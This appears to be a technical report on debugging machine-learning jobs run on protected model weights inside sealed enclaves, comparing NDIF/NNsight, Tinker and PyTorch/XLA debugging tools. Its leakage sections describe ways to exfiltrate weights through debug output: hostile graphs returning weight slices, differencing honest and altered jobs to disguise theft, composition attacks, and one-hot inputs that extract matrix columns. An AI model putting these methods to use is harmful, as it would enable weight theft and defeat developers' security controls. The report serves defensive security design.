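# Debugging compiled graphs on protected model weights, and what debug outputs can leak

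## Running compiled graphs on weights that researchers cannot touch

Debugging a compiled graph on protected weights means finding out why a machine-learning job failed when its author cannot watch it run or look at the model it ran on. This problem arises from proposals to guard the most capable AI models against theft. Under these proposals, researchers send a compiled graph, which is a fixed list of numerical operations, into a sealed computing environment that holds the model, and they get back only arrays of numbers. Debug output is anything else a job returns to explain its behaviour, such as log lines, error text, summary statistics, saved intermediate values or crash files. The researcher needs it to fix the job, but a thief may be able to use it to reconstruct part of the model.

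### Weights, activations and gradients

A tensor is an array of numbers with a shape, such as 8,192 rows by 28,672 columns, and a number type, such as two-byte floating point. A model's weights are the tensors whose values are set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, singles them out because they condense all the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run the model.

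A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by several weight tensors, applies some simple functions and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate values are called activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. An activation dump is a saved copy of the values entering or leaving chosen layers. Gradients are derivatives of the loss, a single number that scores the model's error. They measure how much the loss would change if a weight, activation or input changed slightly. A gradient dump is a saved copy of them. The gradient with respect to a weight tensor has the same shape as the tensor, so a complete set of weight gradients is as large as the model.

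The example model is Meta's Llama 3 70B. Anyone can download it, so it needs no protection, but its published dimensions make exact size calculations possible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672. The width is the number of values that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) between layers. Each layer briefly expands these values to a larger number, the feed-forward width. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) puts the total at 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Most of them are in the feed-forward parts. Each layer has three feed-forward matrices of 8,192 × 28,672, or about 235 million weights each, which adds up to about 56 billion weights over 80 layers. One token's activation between two layers takes only 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kB.

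### Security Level 5 and the weight enclave

RAND's report sorted defences into five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes that adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of the public state of the art and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. No leading developer's current best practice reaches SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft.

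The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Within it, sealed environments called weight enclaves contain the systems that hold and use plaintext weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals happen there when they need direct access to the weights. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments. Researchers can still experiment freely on lesser models in the wider network. An outbound limit caps how many bytes may leave the enclave in a given time.

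Keeping weights out of researchers' reach is not ordinary practice. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security*, a blog post prompted by a new service for fine-tuning hosted models, offers an informed guess that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights. Such a script can save a copy of the weights to disk as easily as it can train the model. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, which makes a narrower interface conceivable.

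A compiled graph is one candidate for that interface. It contains only tensor operations in a fixed order, whereas a Python program can decide at run time what to do next, fetch more code or write a file. A reviewer can therefore read the entire graph, and a signature can cover all of it.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents true and false statements differently. The job feeds the model 1,000 statements and records the last token's activation after layer 40 for each one. It then averages these activations separately for true and false statements, and subtracts one average from the other. The output is one vector of 8,192 numbers, about 16 kB.

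The researcher first writes this in Python against a smaller or openly available proxy model, such as Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. It has no layer 40, so the code reads layer 16 during development. At this stage, the researcher can use debuggers and print statements and has access to the proxy's weights.

The next step is tracing, in which a framework such as PyTorch or JAX runs the Python code once and records each tensor operation. The framework can use fake tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no values, so tracing the 70B model at full size doesn't require 140 GB of memory or permission to read the weights. Code that depends on tensor values can't always be traced this way. For example, if the code is meant to stop when an average exceeds 10, the tracer has no average to compare, and the author must rewrite the branch as a tensor operation. A compiler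 then merges operations, plans memory and produces instructions for the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

The researcher submits the compiled graph, and reviewers test and sign it. The enclave then loads the real weights into the slots the graph leaves open, runs the job, and returns the vector. If the job fails, one option is to replay it, which means running the graph again elsewhere with recorded, random or synthetic tensors in place of the real ones. Synthetic weights are random or constructed numbers with the same shapes and types as the protected weights.

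### How jobs fail

The same job can go wrong in six ways, which look very different from outside.

| Failure | How it could arise in the example | What the researcher sees | Usual remedy with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape or type mismatch | A line assumes the proxy's width of 4,096 and meets 8,192 | A rejected graph or an early stop, perhaps with the two shapes | A print or breakpoint just before the line |
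| Compiler error | The enclave's compiler does not support an operation | No run, and often a long internal message | The compiler's log, then trial and error |
| Memory exhaustion | A batch that fitted beside 16 GB of weights does not fit beside 140 GB | A stop partway, perhaps with the size of the failed request | A memory profiler, or a smaller batch |
| Hang between machines | One machine waits for data that another never sends | Nothing until a timeout | A shell on each machine, to see where it is waiting |
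| NaN values | A division by zero or an overflow yields "not a number", which spreads through later layers | A tensor full of NaN | Prints or breakpoints, layer by layer, back to the first bad value |
| Wrong result, no error | The code reads layer 39, or averages in blank padding | A plausible vector | Prints of intermediate values, checked against expectation |

Researchers usually debug mismatches, NaN values and silent errors with breakpoints and print statements. Fake tensors can replace these for mismatches, since that check needs only shapes and types, and an early trial compilation will catch many compiler errors. Neither helps with NaN or a wrong layer number, because those show up only in values. Even the shape check reveals the real model's dimensions to the researcher, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers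 may regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive.

Familiar debugging tools stop working partly because Python runs during tracing, not inside the enclave. A print statement therefore runs once, before submission, and shows a fake tensor's shape. A breakpoint has no effect in the enclave because there is no Python interpreter to halt. Frameworks offer special print operations that survive compilation, but their text is debug output like any other, so someone has to approve its release from the enclave.

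McCann-Sayles and Verma, who write for the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, describe a similar problem. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, was testing vllm-lens, a tool that copies out activations through small pieces of Python called hooks. The underlying inference software, vLLM, normally records the GPU's operations for one token and then replays the recording. Replay doesn't run the Python hooks, so vllm-lens has to turn recording off to copy anything. In Tinfoil's timings without confidential computing, stock vLLM took 0.445 seconds with recording and 1.589 seconds without it. Pour Demain could accept that slowdown to get its activations, but a graph-only enclave has no such slow mode, so researchers must build any measurement into the graph before submitting it.

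How often each failure occurs on research graphs is unknown, but large training runs give some idea. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failure reports from a cloud vendor's platform, for jobs that averaged 72.8 billion parameters and 941 accelerators. Failures at launch made up 21.3%, crashes during training 57.5%, and hangs or slowdowns 16.6%. Engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. A short analysis job on fewer machines should have fewer failures from broken hardware, the most common cause in that study, and a larger share from its author's mistakes. A single training job can write several terabytes of logs a day, of which only a small part helps with diagnosis. A channel with enough capacity for all those logs could carry the 140 GB example model out many times over.

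Hangs are hard to debug even for engineers with full access, because a hung job writes no logs until it times out, typically after 30 or 60 minutes. They account for over 10% of incidents in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). NaN values are also hard to diagnose, because bad data, code bugs and faulty hardware can all cause them.

The hardest published case required inspecting the weights themselves. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes how engineers on a training system built for that many GPUs traced one silent corruption to 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had jumped by more than 10 million. The 37 interruptions of this general kind each took several hours to several days to explain. An outside researcher could not have searched the weights for those parameters. A graph that returned the largest value in each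 weight tensor would have identified the right tensor with a few bytes of output, although a largest value is, strictly speaking, one of the weights.

### Two ways for debug output to leak weights

A dump can leak even when everyone involved is honest. A researcher requests activations to find the source of a NaN, the enclave releases them, and they end up on a workstation or file server that is less well guarded. A thief who breaks in there did not choose the graph and gets only what honest debugging required. But dumps accumulate, and an intruder who stays for a year collects a year's worth. Reviewing graphs does not prevent this, because the graphs are legitimate. The risk depends on how much a legitimate dump reveals about the weights, how many dumps exist and how long people keep them.

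A hostile graph is one written to return weights, submitted by an insider or by someone who has taken over a researcher's workstation. Because the weights are inputs to every graph, the theft can be a single operation that selects 8,192 entries of a matrix and returns them. The output has the same shape, type and size as the legitimate vector in the example. Removing all 70 billion weights this way would take about 8.5 million jobs, but debug outputs can be much larger. An activation dump for one layer, over 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens, holds 500,000 × 16,384 bytes, or 8.2 GB, so 18 outputs of that size could hold the whole model.

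An attacker could also make the theft less obvious by submitting the honest job, submitting it again with a slice of weights added to the answer, and subtracting one result from the other. Each output would look like a noisy vector of activations. Redwood Research notes that an insider might split the weights into fragments and take them one at a time, and that very large files are normal in machine-learning work. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a related method, the composition attack, in which a compromised host machine combines individually authorised operations to get data out. One remedy they suggest is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved sequence.

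Reviewing graphs may stop a hostile one, and secure storage can protect a legitimate debug dump, but neither can replace the other. The outbound limit applies in both cases because it counts bytes regardless of who requested them or why.

### What developers have made public

No AI developer appears to have publicly described running a graph-only interface on frontier weights. The closest statement from a developer about its own research is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In an update of October 19, 2026, the company reported building prototype environments that imitate air-gapped operation and running workloads in them to learn how much they would reduce productivity. It did not focus on matching physical security, and it did not publish the interface or the productivity loss it measured. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

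Google has come closer to the proxy-and-submit pattern with outsiders' code. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure. The model's owner can supply a mock version for the evaluator to write code against. Both parties approve the code, which then runs in a hardware-encrypted enclave and outputs aggregate metrics. This matches the pattern well, including its main drawback. Trask and colleagues found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead. Every bug fix that changes the code would presumably need approval again.

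The match is only partial, though, because the parties submitted whole programs instead of traced graphs. The design lets either side hide portions of its code if those portions call only operations from an approved list, which makes them somewhat like a graph. In the pilot, however, rewriting Gemini's proprietary components to fit that rule was too much work, and the evaluator accepted code that it could not fully inspect. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would expose a model's internal signals without its raw parameters, but the layer that would do this has not been implemented yet.

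Evidence about debugging under these conditions therefore has to come from systems that share some of them. Remote research services run outsiders' experiments on hosted models, mostly ones with public weights. Compiler tools show what debug output is available from a graph when nobody restricts it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on servers without a shell or a debugger, but to protect users' data rather than model weights. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, protects patients' privacy by having users write code on dummy data and having people check every output. The evidence on leakage includes incidents in which debug output exposed secrets. Where nobody has published a measurement on a protected model, this report uses arithmetic on the shapes of Llama 3 70B.

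## NDIF and Tinker: research on models hosted elsewhere

Two public services already keep research code on one machine and model weights on another. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, runs experiments on the internals of the models it hosts. Researchers write these experiments with NNsight, a Python library from the same team. Tinker, a product of the AI company Thinking Machines, runs fine-tuning jobs. Its launch prompted the Redwood Research post on how developers' own researchers fine-tune models. Neither service gives users a shell on the server, so they have to diagnose failed jobs from what the server returns.

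### How an NNsight experiment reaches the model

NDIF exists because large models are expensive to run. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 papers on the inner workings of neural networks. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, although much better open models existed. NDIF loads each large model once, on a shared server, and lets many researchers experiment on it.

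In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". In the layer numbered 16, the experiment takes the values entering the last feed-forward matrix, sets three of them to 10 at the last token, and lets the run continue. The model's next word changes to "lie".

The researcher writes these steps inside a `with` block, a Python construct that lets a library control how the enclosed lines run. In the paper's version, NNsight doesn't execute the lines straight away. It builds an intervention graph from them, which is a record of the experiment's operations and of the points where they touch the model. Formally, the model is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V holds the values, A the operations and E the connections between them. The experiment has its own values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of edge join it to the model:

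- A getter, in V × A′, carries a value from the model to an operation in the experiment.
- A setter, in V′ × A, carries a value from the experiment back to an operation in the model.

In the example, a getter fetches the values entering the matrix, the experiment replaces three of them, and a setter puts the altered tensor back. Another getter fetches the model's final output, which the researcher has marked "save". The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use layer 40's output to alter layer 16 in the same run.

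When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to bytes and, with `remote=True`, sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server runs the model up to each getter or setter, performs the experiment's operations there, and resumes the model with the result. At the end, it returns the values marked "save" and discards the rest.

The size of the result depends on what the researcher saves. The paper's example saves the whole output, which contains a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position in the prompt. For a five-token prompt, at two bytes per score, that is about 1.3 MB. Picking the highest-scoring token inside the block would return a single integer identifying the same word.

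NDIF's server allows only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to weights, so that one user's experiment cannot disturb another's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon runs arbitrary code inside the model, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

Preloading a model saves most of the time a short experiment takes. On a machine with four H100 GPUs, NNsight took 6.0 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.34 seconds to run an activation patch on 32 prompts. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt's run into another's to see how the answer changes. In a second test, on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF skipped the loading but added a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster from about 3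 billion parameters upwards. On the public service, a job may also have to queue.

The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over many contributors' machines. To change an activation in the middle of a run, a Petals user downloads it, edits it and sends it back. NDIF makes the edit and calculates the final measure on the server, then returns only that measure. This difference matters for leakage as well as speed. Over a network of about 60 MB per second, the two services were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching. For the 70B example model, the activations of 32 prompts of 20 tokens at one layer take up 32 × 20 × 16,384 bytes, or 10.5 MB. One two-byte score per prompt takes up 64 bytes in total, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

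### From intervention graphs to Python source

NNsight now runs the user's code directly instead of recording a graph. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a prerelease of version 0.5 that could run any code inside the `with` block, and said users had often requested both this and easier debugging. According to the guide for versions 0.5 and later, NNsight extracts the block's source code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer, receives the real tensor and continues. The package page for NNsight 0.8.4, released on November 23, 2026, still describes the library this way.

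In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) also replaced the bytecode sent to the server with source text. Bytecode is a compiled form of Python that differs between releases, so the change lets a user on Python 3.10 send a job to a server on Python 3.11. The user's machine compresses the code, posts it to NDIF and receives a job number, while a second connection carries status messages. When the job finishes, the user's machine downloads the saved values from an address the server supplies.

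These changes make debugging easier, but they move NDIF away from the interface that a weight enclave would need. An ordinary `if` now works on real values, so researchers can run code that stops when an average exceeds 10 without rewriting it, as a traced graph would require. But anyone approving such a job would have to read a program with branches and loops instead of a fixed list of operations. The remote execution section of NNsight's technical document describes a whitelist of Python modules, which limits what the program can load but doesn't turn it back into a graph. The NDIF team began with graphs and gave them up partly because users wanted to run ordinary code, which suggests that a graph-only interface is much less convenient for researchers.

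### Debugging without access to the server

An NNsight user can catch many mistakes before submitting an experiment. By default, the library builds the model's structure without loading its weights, so even a 70-billion-parameter model's structure fits on a laptop. The `scan` command then runs the experiment on that structure with fake tensors. For example, if a researcher computes a vector on the 8B model and tries to add it to the 70B model's activations, `scan` fails on the researcher's own machine because the vector has 4,096 numbers and the activations have 8,192.

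The next step is to run the same code on a small model locally, without `remote=True`. There, `breakpoint()` opens a normal debugger in the middle of the run, where you can inspect real activations. Different model families name their layers differently (GPT-2's are under `transformer.h`, Llama's under `model.layers`), but NNsight can rename them so that one script works on both. A small local model won't reveal problems that appear only in larger models, such as running out of memory.

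If the remote job raises an error, the user needs to know which line caused it. NNsight extracts the user's code from its file and compiles it into a new function, so an unprocessed error would point into the library's internals. NNsight therefore translates the line numbers back to the user's file and keeps the original error type. A debug setting restores the internal steps. Errors involving gradients are harder to read because they identify a tensor by a long number instead of by its layer.

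Print statements inside the block also work remotely, and their output comes back as log messages while the job runs. Other messages give the job's status: received, queued, dispatched to the model, running, or completed. Since January 2026 the display has also shown how long the job has spent in each state, according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026), which helps with diagnosing hangs. A job that stays in "queued" is waiting for the model to become free, while a short job that stays in "running" for ten minutes is probably stuck.

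Some failures come from differences between the two machines. In February 2025, for example, users had to update NNsight to run anything on NDIF because the hosted models had moved to version 0.4. Fiotto-Kaufman's update added a `compare()` function that lists the Python and package versions on both machines and highlights mismatches in critical packages such as NNsight, PyTorch and Transformers, the library that defines most of the models.

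A mismatch can also produce a wrong answer with no error. NNsight's guide to version 0.5 reads the activations of a GPT-2 layer as `.output[0]`, the first item in a group of outputs. The page for version 0.8.4 describes the same output as a plain tensor, on which `.output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. Code written for the old form could use only the first statement when its author meant to use all 1,000. The result may well have a plausible shape, and `compare()` is the quickest way to see that the two machines differ.

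NDIF can also pause a remote job while the user's machine runs part of the code on live values, which is the closest it comes to a remote breakpoint. A weight enclave could hardly allow this, because it opens a two-way channel into a running job and the SL5 draft prohibits interactive coding environments.

All the other methods could work in an enclave, though each needs something from the enclave's operator. Shape checks need the model's code and dimensions, and `compare()` needs a list of installed software. Error messages need a reviewer or an automatic filter. Print statements are the hardest to allow, because the same command that prints a shape in a few bytes can print every number in a tensor.

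### A failing experiment, from error to fix

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the feed-forward output for a statement's last token differs between two layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model. The first draft runs locally on the 8B model and uses layers 16 and 8 in place of 40 and 20:

```python
gaps = []
with model.trace(statement):
    late = model.model.layers[16].mlp.output[:, -1]
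    early = model.model.layers[8].mlp.output[:, -1]
    gaps.append((late - early).save())
```

It stops with an `OutOfOrderError`. According to the message, the run missed the value for layer 8's output, and the traceback points to the line that defines `early`. The value's name ends in `i0`, which means the first pass through the model.

The error comes from the order of the requests, not from a fault in layer 8. The code requested layer 16 first, so the thread waited while the model ran layers 0 to 16. By the time the code requested layer 8, that layer had already run. Swapping the two lines fixes this. According to NNsight's guide, the same mistake can also cause a deadlock, in which case the user would see no error. The paper's intervention graph did not have this problem because two getters can appear in any order, so the error is a consequence of running real Python.

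With the lines swapped, the local run works, and `gaps` contains one vector of 4,096 numbers. The researcher changes the layer numbers to 20 and 40, adds `remote=True` and submits the job. It reaches "completed" without an error, but `gaps` is empty.

To find out whether the calculation or the return failed, the researcher adds `print((late - early).shape)` inside the block and submits again. A log message comes back with the shape 1 × 8,192, so the server did compute the vector and the fault must lie in how it returns. The list `gaps` exists only on the researcher's machine, and code running on the server can't add anything to it. The local test passed because the code and the list were on the same machine. The repaired version saves the vector under a name of its own:

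```python
with model.trace(statement, remote=True):
    early = model.model.layers[20].mlp.output[:, -1]
    late = model.model.layers[40].mlp.output[:, -1]
    gap = (late - early).save()
```

Finding both bugs took one error message, one printed shape and three remote runs, including the final one. The debug output contained no activations or weights. An enclave could have released all of it in a fixed format with fields for error type, line number, layer name and shape, but each of the three runs would have gone through review.

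Finding the source of a NaN takes almost as little data. The researcher can loop over the 80 layers inside the block, check whether each output contains a NaN, and save the 80 yes-or-no answers. Stored as one bit each, the answers fit in 10 bytes, and the first "yes" identifies the layer where the NaN appeared. Saving the layers' full outputs for a single 500-token prompt would take 80 × 500 × 16,384 bytes, or about 655 MB.

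### What Tinker's calls return

Tinker lets its users inspect much less. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) described the service at its launch as a way to fine-tune open-weight models through simple Python calls, without managing a GPU cluster. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the documentation's overview page, now gives the range of model sizes as 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. The user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer and calls the service at each step.

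Tinker trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Training leaves the original matrix W fixed and adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. The example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* sets the rank, the narrow dimension of B and A, to 32. At that rank, an 8,192 × 28,672 matrix, which has 235 million numbers, needs only 32 × (8,192 + 28,672), or about 1.2 million, trainable numbers.

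A training step takes two calls. The first, `forward_backward`, sends a batch of examples and the name of a loss function to the service, which runs the model, computes the loss and accumulates the gradients. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference for version 0.38.0, lists the reply's contents as the outputs, loss and gradients, although its examples read only the loss and any extra metrics. The second call, `optim_step`, uses the gradients to update the trainable matrices and returns a short response. The user can then call `sample` to get text from the trained model, or `save_state` to store a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and get its path. None of these replies include activations.

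The most flexible call is `forward_backward_custom`, which lets the user invent a loss function. In its basic form, the function runs on the user's own machine. The service sends back the log probability ℓₜ of each target token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The user's code combines these numbers into a single loss L. To train on L, the service doesn't need to know the function. By the chain rule,

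∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) × (∂ℓₜ/∂θ),

where θ stands for the trainable weights. Only the second factor requires the model. The user's machine can calculate the first, which is one number per token.

According to the reference, only the target tokens and their weights go to the server, out of all the fields attached to each example for use in the loss. These weights set how much each token counts and are separate from the model's weights. The two fields are enough to reproduce the gradient of a custom loss L. The standard cross-entropy loss with token weights wₜ is −Σₜ wₜℓₜ, where ℓₜ is the log-probability of token t, so a pass with wₜ = −∂L/∂ℓₜ has exactly the gradient of L. For example, suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.25, so that ℓ = −1.386, and the user's loss is (ℓ + 1)². The derivative of that loss is −0.773, so running the standard loss with a token weight of 0.773 gives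 the same gradient for the model's weights.

This split helps with debugging because the custom loss is ordinary Python on the user's machine, where breakpoints and print statements work on real log probabilities. It also keeps the replies small. A batch of 1,000 examples with 500 tokens each produces 500,000 log probabilities, or 2 MB at four bytes each. The activations of one layer of the 70B model over the same tokens take 8.2 GB.

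If a custom loss fails on the user's side, the Tinker client rejects all queued and later training requests, so the first error in the log may be the only one that matters. Tinker can also run some custom losses on the server, in a single forward and backward pass, but a breakpoint on the user's machine can't pause those.

### Training bugs that Tinker users can find

Users can mostly debug the data and the loss themselves, because both start out on the user's machine, but they can't do the same for bugs inside the model.

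| Bug | What the user sees | Can the user find the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens shifted by one place | High loss even on easy text | Yes, by decoding inputs and targets side by side |
| Wrong sign in a custom loss | The loss improves while samples get worse | Yes, with a breakpoint in the loss function |
| Weight decay missing after a move from PyTorch | Slightly different training results | Yes, but only from the documentation: Tinker's default is zero, unlike PyTorch's |
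| Checkpoint loaded without the optimizer's state | Perhaps a jump in loss after a restart | Yes, from the name of the loading call |
| Samples from out-of-date weights | Samples lag behind training | Usually, by repeating the test with a fixed snapshot |
| NaN inside one layer | A loss of NaN | Only the example that triggers it, not the layer |
| Faulty server code or hardware | Odd losses or samples, if anything | No, only Thinking Machines can |

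The out-of-date samples come from an optional mode in which a sampler shares weights with a model that is still training. New weights take time to spread across the servers, so the sampler may use the old ones until they arrive. In reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own samples, out-of-date samples can look like a fault in the algorithm.

A Tinker user who gets a NaN can search for the example that causes it. Tinker's `forward` call computes a loss without gradients, so the user can split a batch of 1,024 examples in half, test one half, and keep whichever half contains the problem. If a single example is responsible, ten tests will find it. That may be enough if the example is malformed, but if the example is fine and the arithmetic overflows in layer 60, the user can only report the problem. An NNsight user on NDIF could find the layer in a single run.

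So users of the narrower service get less information about the model and can explain fewer failures. Tinker's users can tolerate this because Thinking Machines debugs the servers, and the overview lists hardware failures among the things the company handles. A weight enclave could divide the work the same way, but its staff would then need to be able to debug inside it.

### Open weights and readable parameters

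Both services work mainly with weights that anyone can download. NNsight's site lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models on NDIF, and Tinker's catalogue consists of open-weight models. A user who extracted a base model through either service would gain nothing, so the operators have had little reason to measure how much debug output reveals about the weights. Neither service has been tested against a user who wants the weights, which is the most important test for an enclave.

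Some features conflict with keeping model weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' project page lists access to model parameters as one of NNsight's main features. Thinking Machines lets users download the weights they have trained, and the current client can encrypt the exported files so that only chosen recipients can open them. This encryption protects the customer's model from outsiders, whereas an enclave has to protect the developer's model from the people using it.

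Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to secret models, and say they designed the system with such concerns in mind. NDIF's block on reading parameters directly would help but wouldn't be enough. The paper's own example sets the values entering a matrix, and a user can save what comes out just as easily. If a user enters a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, the matrix multiplication returns one column of the weights. Repeating this for all 8,192 input positions of a feed-forward matrix in the 70B model returns the whole matrix, 470 MB in total, and every output would look like an ordinary activation.

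## PyTorch and XLA: logs and dumps from compiled programs

NDIF and Tinker users see only what those services return from a failed job. Machine learning compilers can record much more. PyTorch has its own compiler, `torch.compile`. XLA compiles JAX programs and also accepts programs from PyTorch and TensorFlow. The debugging tools for both compilers are designed for users who own the model and can read any file on the machine.

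When weights are protected, how a researcher can get a debug record depends on where it appears. Compiling, like tracing, can usually be done without the weights, so a researcher can often compile on an unprotected machine and read the compiler's logs there. Once the job starts, the host process (the CPU program that sends work to the accelerators) can write logs inside the enclave, but somebody has to approve their release. If only tensors come back, the graph has to compute its own debug output and return it as an extra tensor.

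### Debugging on a CPU before compiling

AWS Neuron's *Debugging model code*, a guide to Amazon's software for its own AI chips, recommends debugging without the compiler first. The developer sets one option to run the model on a CPU and another to run it eagerly, meaning Python carries out each operation as it reaches it. Print statements then show real values, and breakpoints work in a single-process run. The guide, last updated in June 2026, says the chips do not support eager mode yet.

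Debugging gets much harder once the compiler is on. A breakpoint still shows the variables defined so far, but stepping to the next line crashes the debugger. On the chips, printing a tensor's shape can make compilation fail with an error about too many "partition dimensions", which doesn't indicate that the print statement caused the failure.

For protected weights, the CPU run would use a proxy model or synthetic weights. A model with two of the 70B model's 80 layers keeps the real widths and needs less than 10 GB, so it fits on a workstation. The run can catch shape mismatches and averages that include padding, but not compiler errors, hangs between accelerators, or a NaN that depends on the real weights.

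### What the compilers write

Setting the variable `TORCH_TRACE` to a directory makes `torch.compile` write a structured log there, with a separate trace for each process in a distributed job. PyTorch's *Add structured trace logs* introduced the format. Each entry starts with a single line of JSON, a machine-readable text format, which holds context such as which compilation the entry belongs to. A longer payload, such as a whole program, can follow. An enclave could release the JSON lines and withhold the payloads.

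The tool tlparse turns the log into a web page. According to PyTorch's *tlparse / TORCH_TRACE* (2025), the report can include the graph as PyTorch captured it, the graph with the backward pass added, and the code generated for the accelerator. It also lists compilation errors and metrics, and includes a script that can run the graph on dummy inputs.

Graph breaks are often the most useful log entries. When `torch.compile` meets code that it can't trace, it compiles what it has so far, lets Python run the untraceable code, and starts a new graph afterwards. This normally just slows the program down, but a graph-only enclave runs no Python, so the program can't run there. The log shows the line and the reason for each break. PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* lists "Data-dependent jump" as the reason when an `if` depends on a tensor's value. The usual fix is `torch.cond`, which puts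 both branches into the graph.

Recompilation records show why a compiled graph no longer fits its inputs. Before each run, PyTorch uses checks called guards to test the assumptions it made during tracing, such as an input's shape. If a researcher traces a graph for 1,000 statements and then supplies 1,001, the log shows a size mismatch, with the expected and actual numbers. PyTorch normally recompiles the function, up to eight times by default, and then falls back to running it uncompiled. An enclave that runs only signed graphs can do neither, so the researcher should declare in advance that the number of statements may vary.

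XLA's equivalent is a dump of the program in HLO, the format that XLA compiles. OpenXLA's *Dump HLO Computations* describes the `--xla_dump_to` flag, which writes the program as text before and after optimisation. A second flag adds a copy after each compiler pass whose name matches a pattern. Comparing the copies shows which pass merged or moved an operation. JAX's `jax_log_compiles` option logs how long tracing, lowering to HLO and compilation each took.

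All of these records can be produced without the real weights, and some without the real hardware. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* explains how to compile for a GPU using only a text file that describes the GPU. The main complication is autotuning, in which XLA times several versions of an operation on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Without a GPU, the user has to turn autotuning off or load earlier results from a file. An example results entry in the documentation contains the program text of a matrix multiplication and its run time of 31,744 nanoseconds.

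An operator could publish the compiler versions and hardware description of an enclave so that researchers could find most compiler errors before submitting anything, but the researchers would then learn the model's architecture. PyTorch warns users not to share a trace log from a sensitive model, because the log contains all of the model's code, but not the weights.

### Hangs between machines

A hung job can't return a tensor, so the host process has to do the recording. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* describes a tool for hangs in collectives, which are operations such as adding up copies of a tensor from every accelerator. A collective can finish only when every accelerator in the group takes part. By default, PyTorch waits ten minutes before it interrupts the job, and the first process to report the timeout is rarely the one that caused it.

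The Flight Recorder keeps a list of recent collectives in each process's CPU memory. Each entry records the collective's sequence number, its type, the sizes and data types of its tensors, the lines of code that called it, and its state (missing, scheduled, started or completed). On a timeout, every process writes its list to storage. `fr_trace` then lines up the lists and reports mismatches. For example, if seven of eight accelerators have started collective 81 and the eighth never scheduled it, debugging can focus on the eighth.

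At Meta, almost all such timeouts came from accelerators getting out of step, so a longer timeout would not have helped. CPU-side problems caused more than 60% of the timeouts in every training framework that PyTorch's engineers examined. One common source was Python code that took different branches on different machines. A fixed graph should remove many of those cases, since every machine runs operations decided in advance. Network and hardware faults, which caused another 20–30%, would remain.

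A fixed graph also makes the recorder's output safer to release, because the types, sizes and order of the collectives are known before the job starts and the output adds only their progress. For one group of eight accelerators, eight sequence numbers and eight states, about 40 bytes in total, would describe the hang. The recorder may first need changes to work with CUDA graphs, the record-and-replay technique that vLLM uses, because PyTorch lists that support as future work.

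### Printing values from a running program

Both frameworks can print tensor values from compiled code, but only if a host process receives them. JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints* explains that `jax.debug.print` copies a value from the accelerator to the host, where Python prints it. It is a thin wrapper around `jax.debug.callback`, which passes the value to any Python function the programmer chooses. In JAX's *Introduction to debugging*, that function writes to a log, but it could also write to a file or a network connection. A reviewer reading the graph can see that a tensor is sent to a function but can't see the function's code, so a graph-only enclave would have to reject callbacks.

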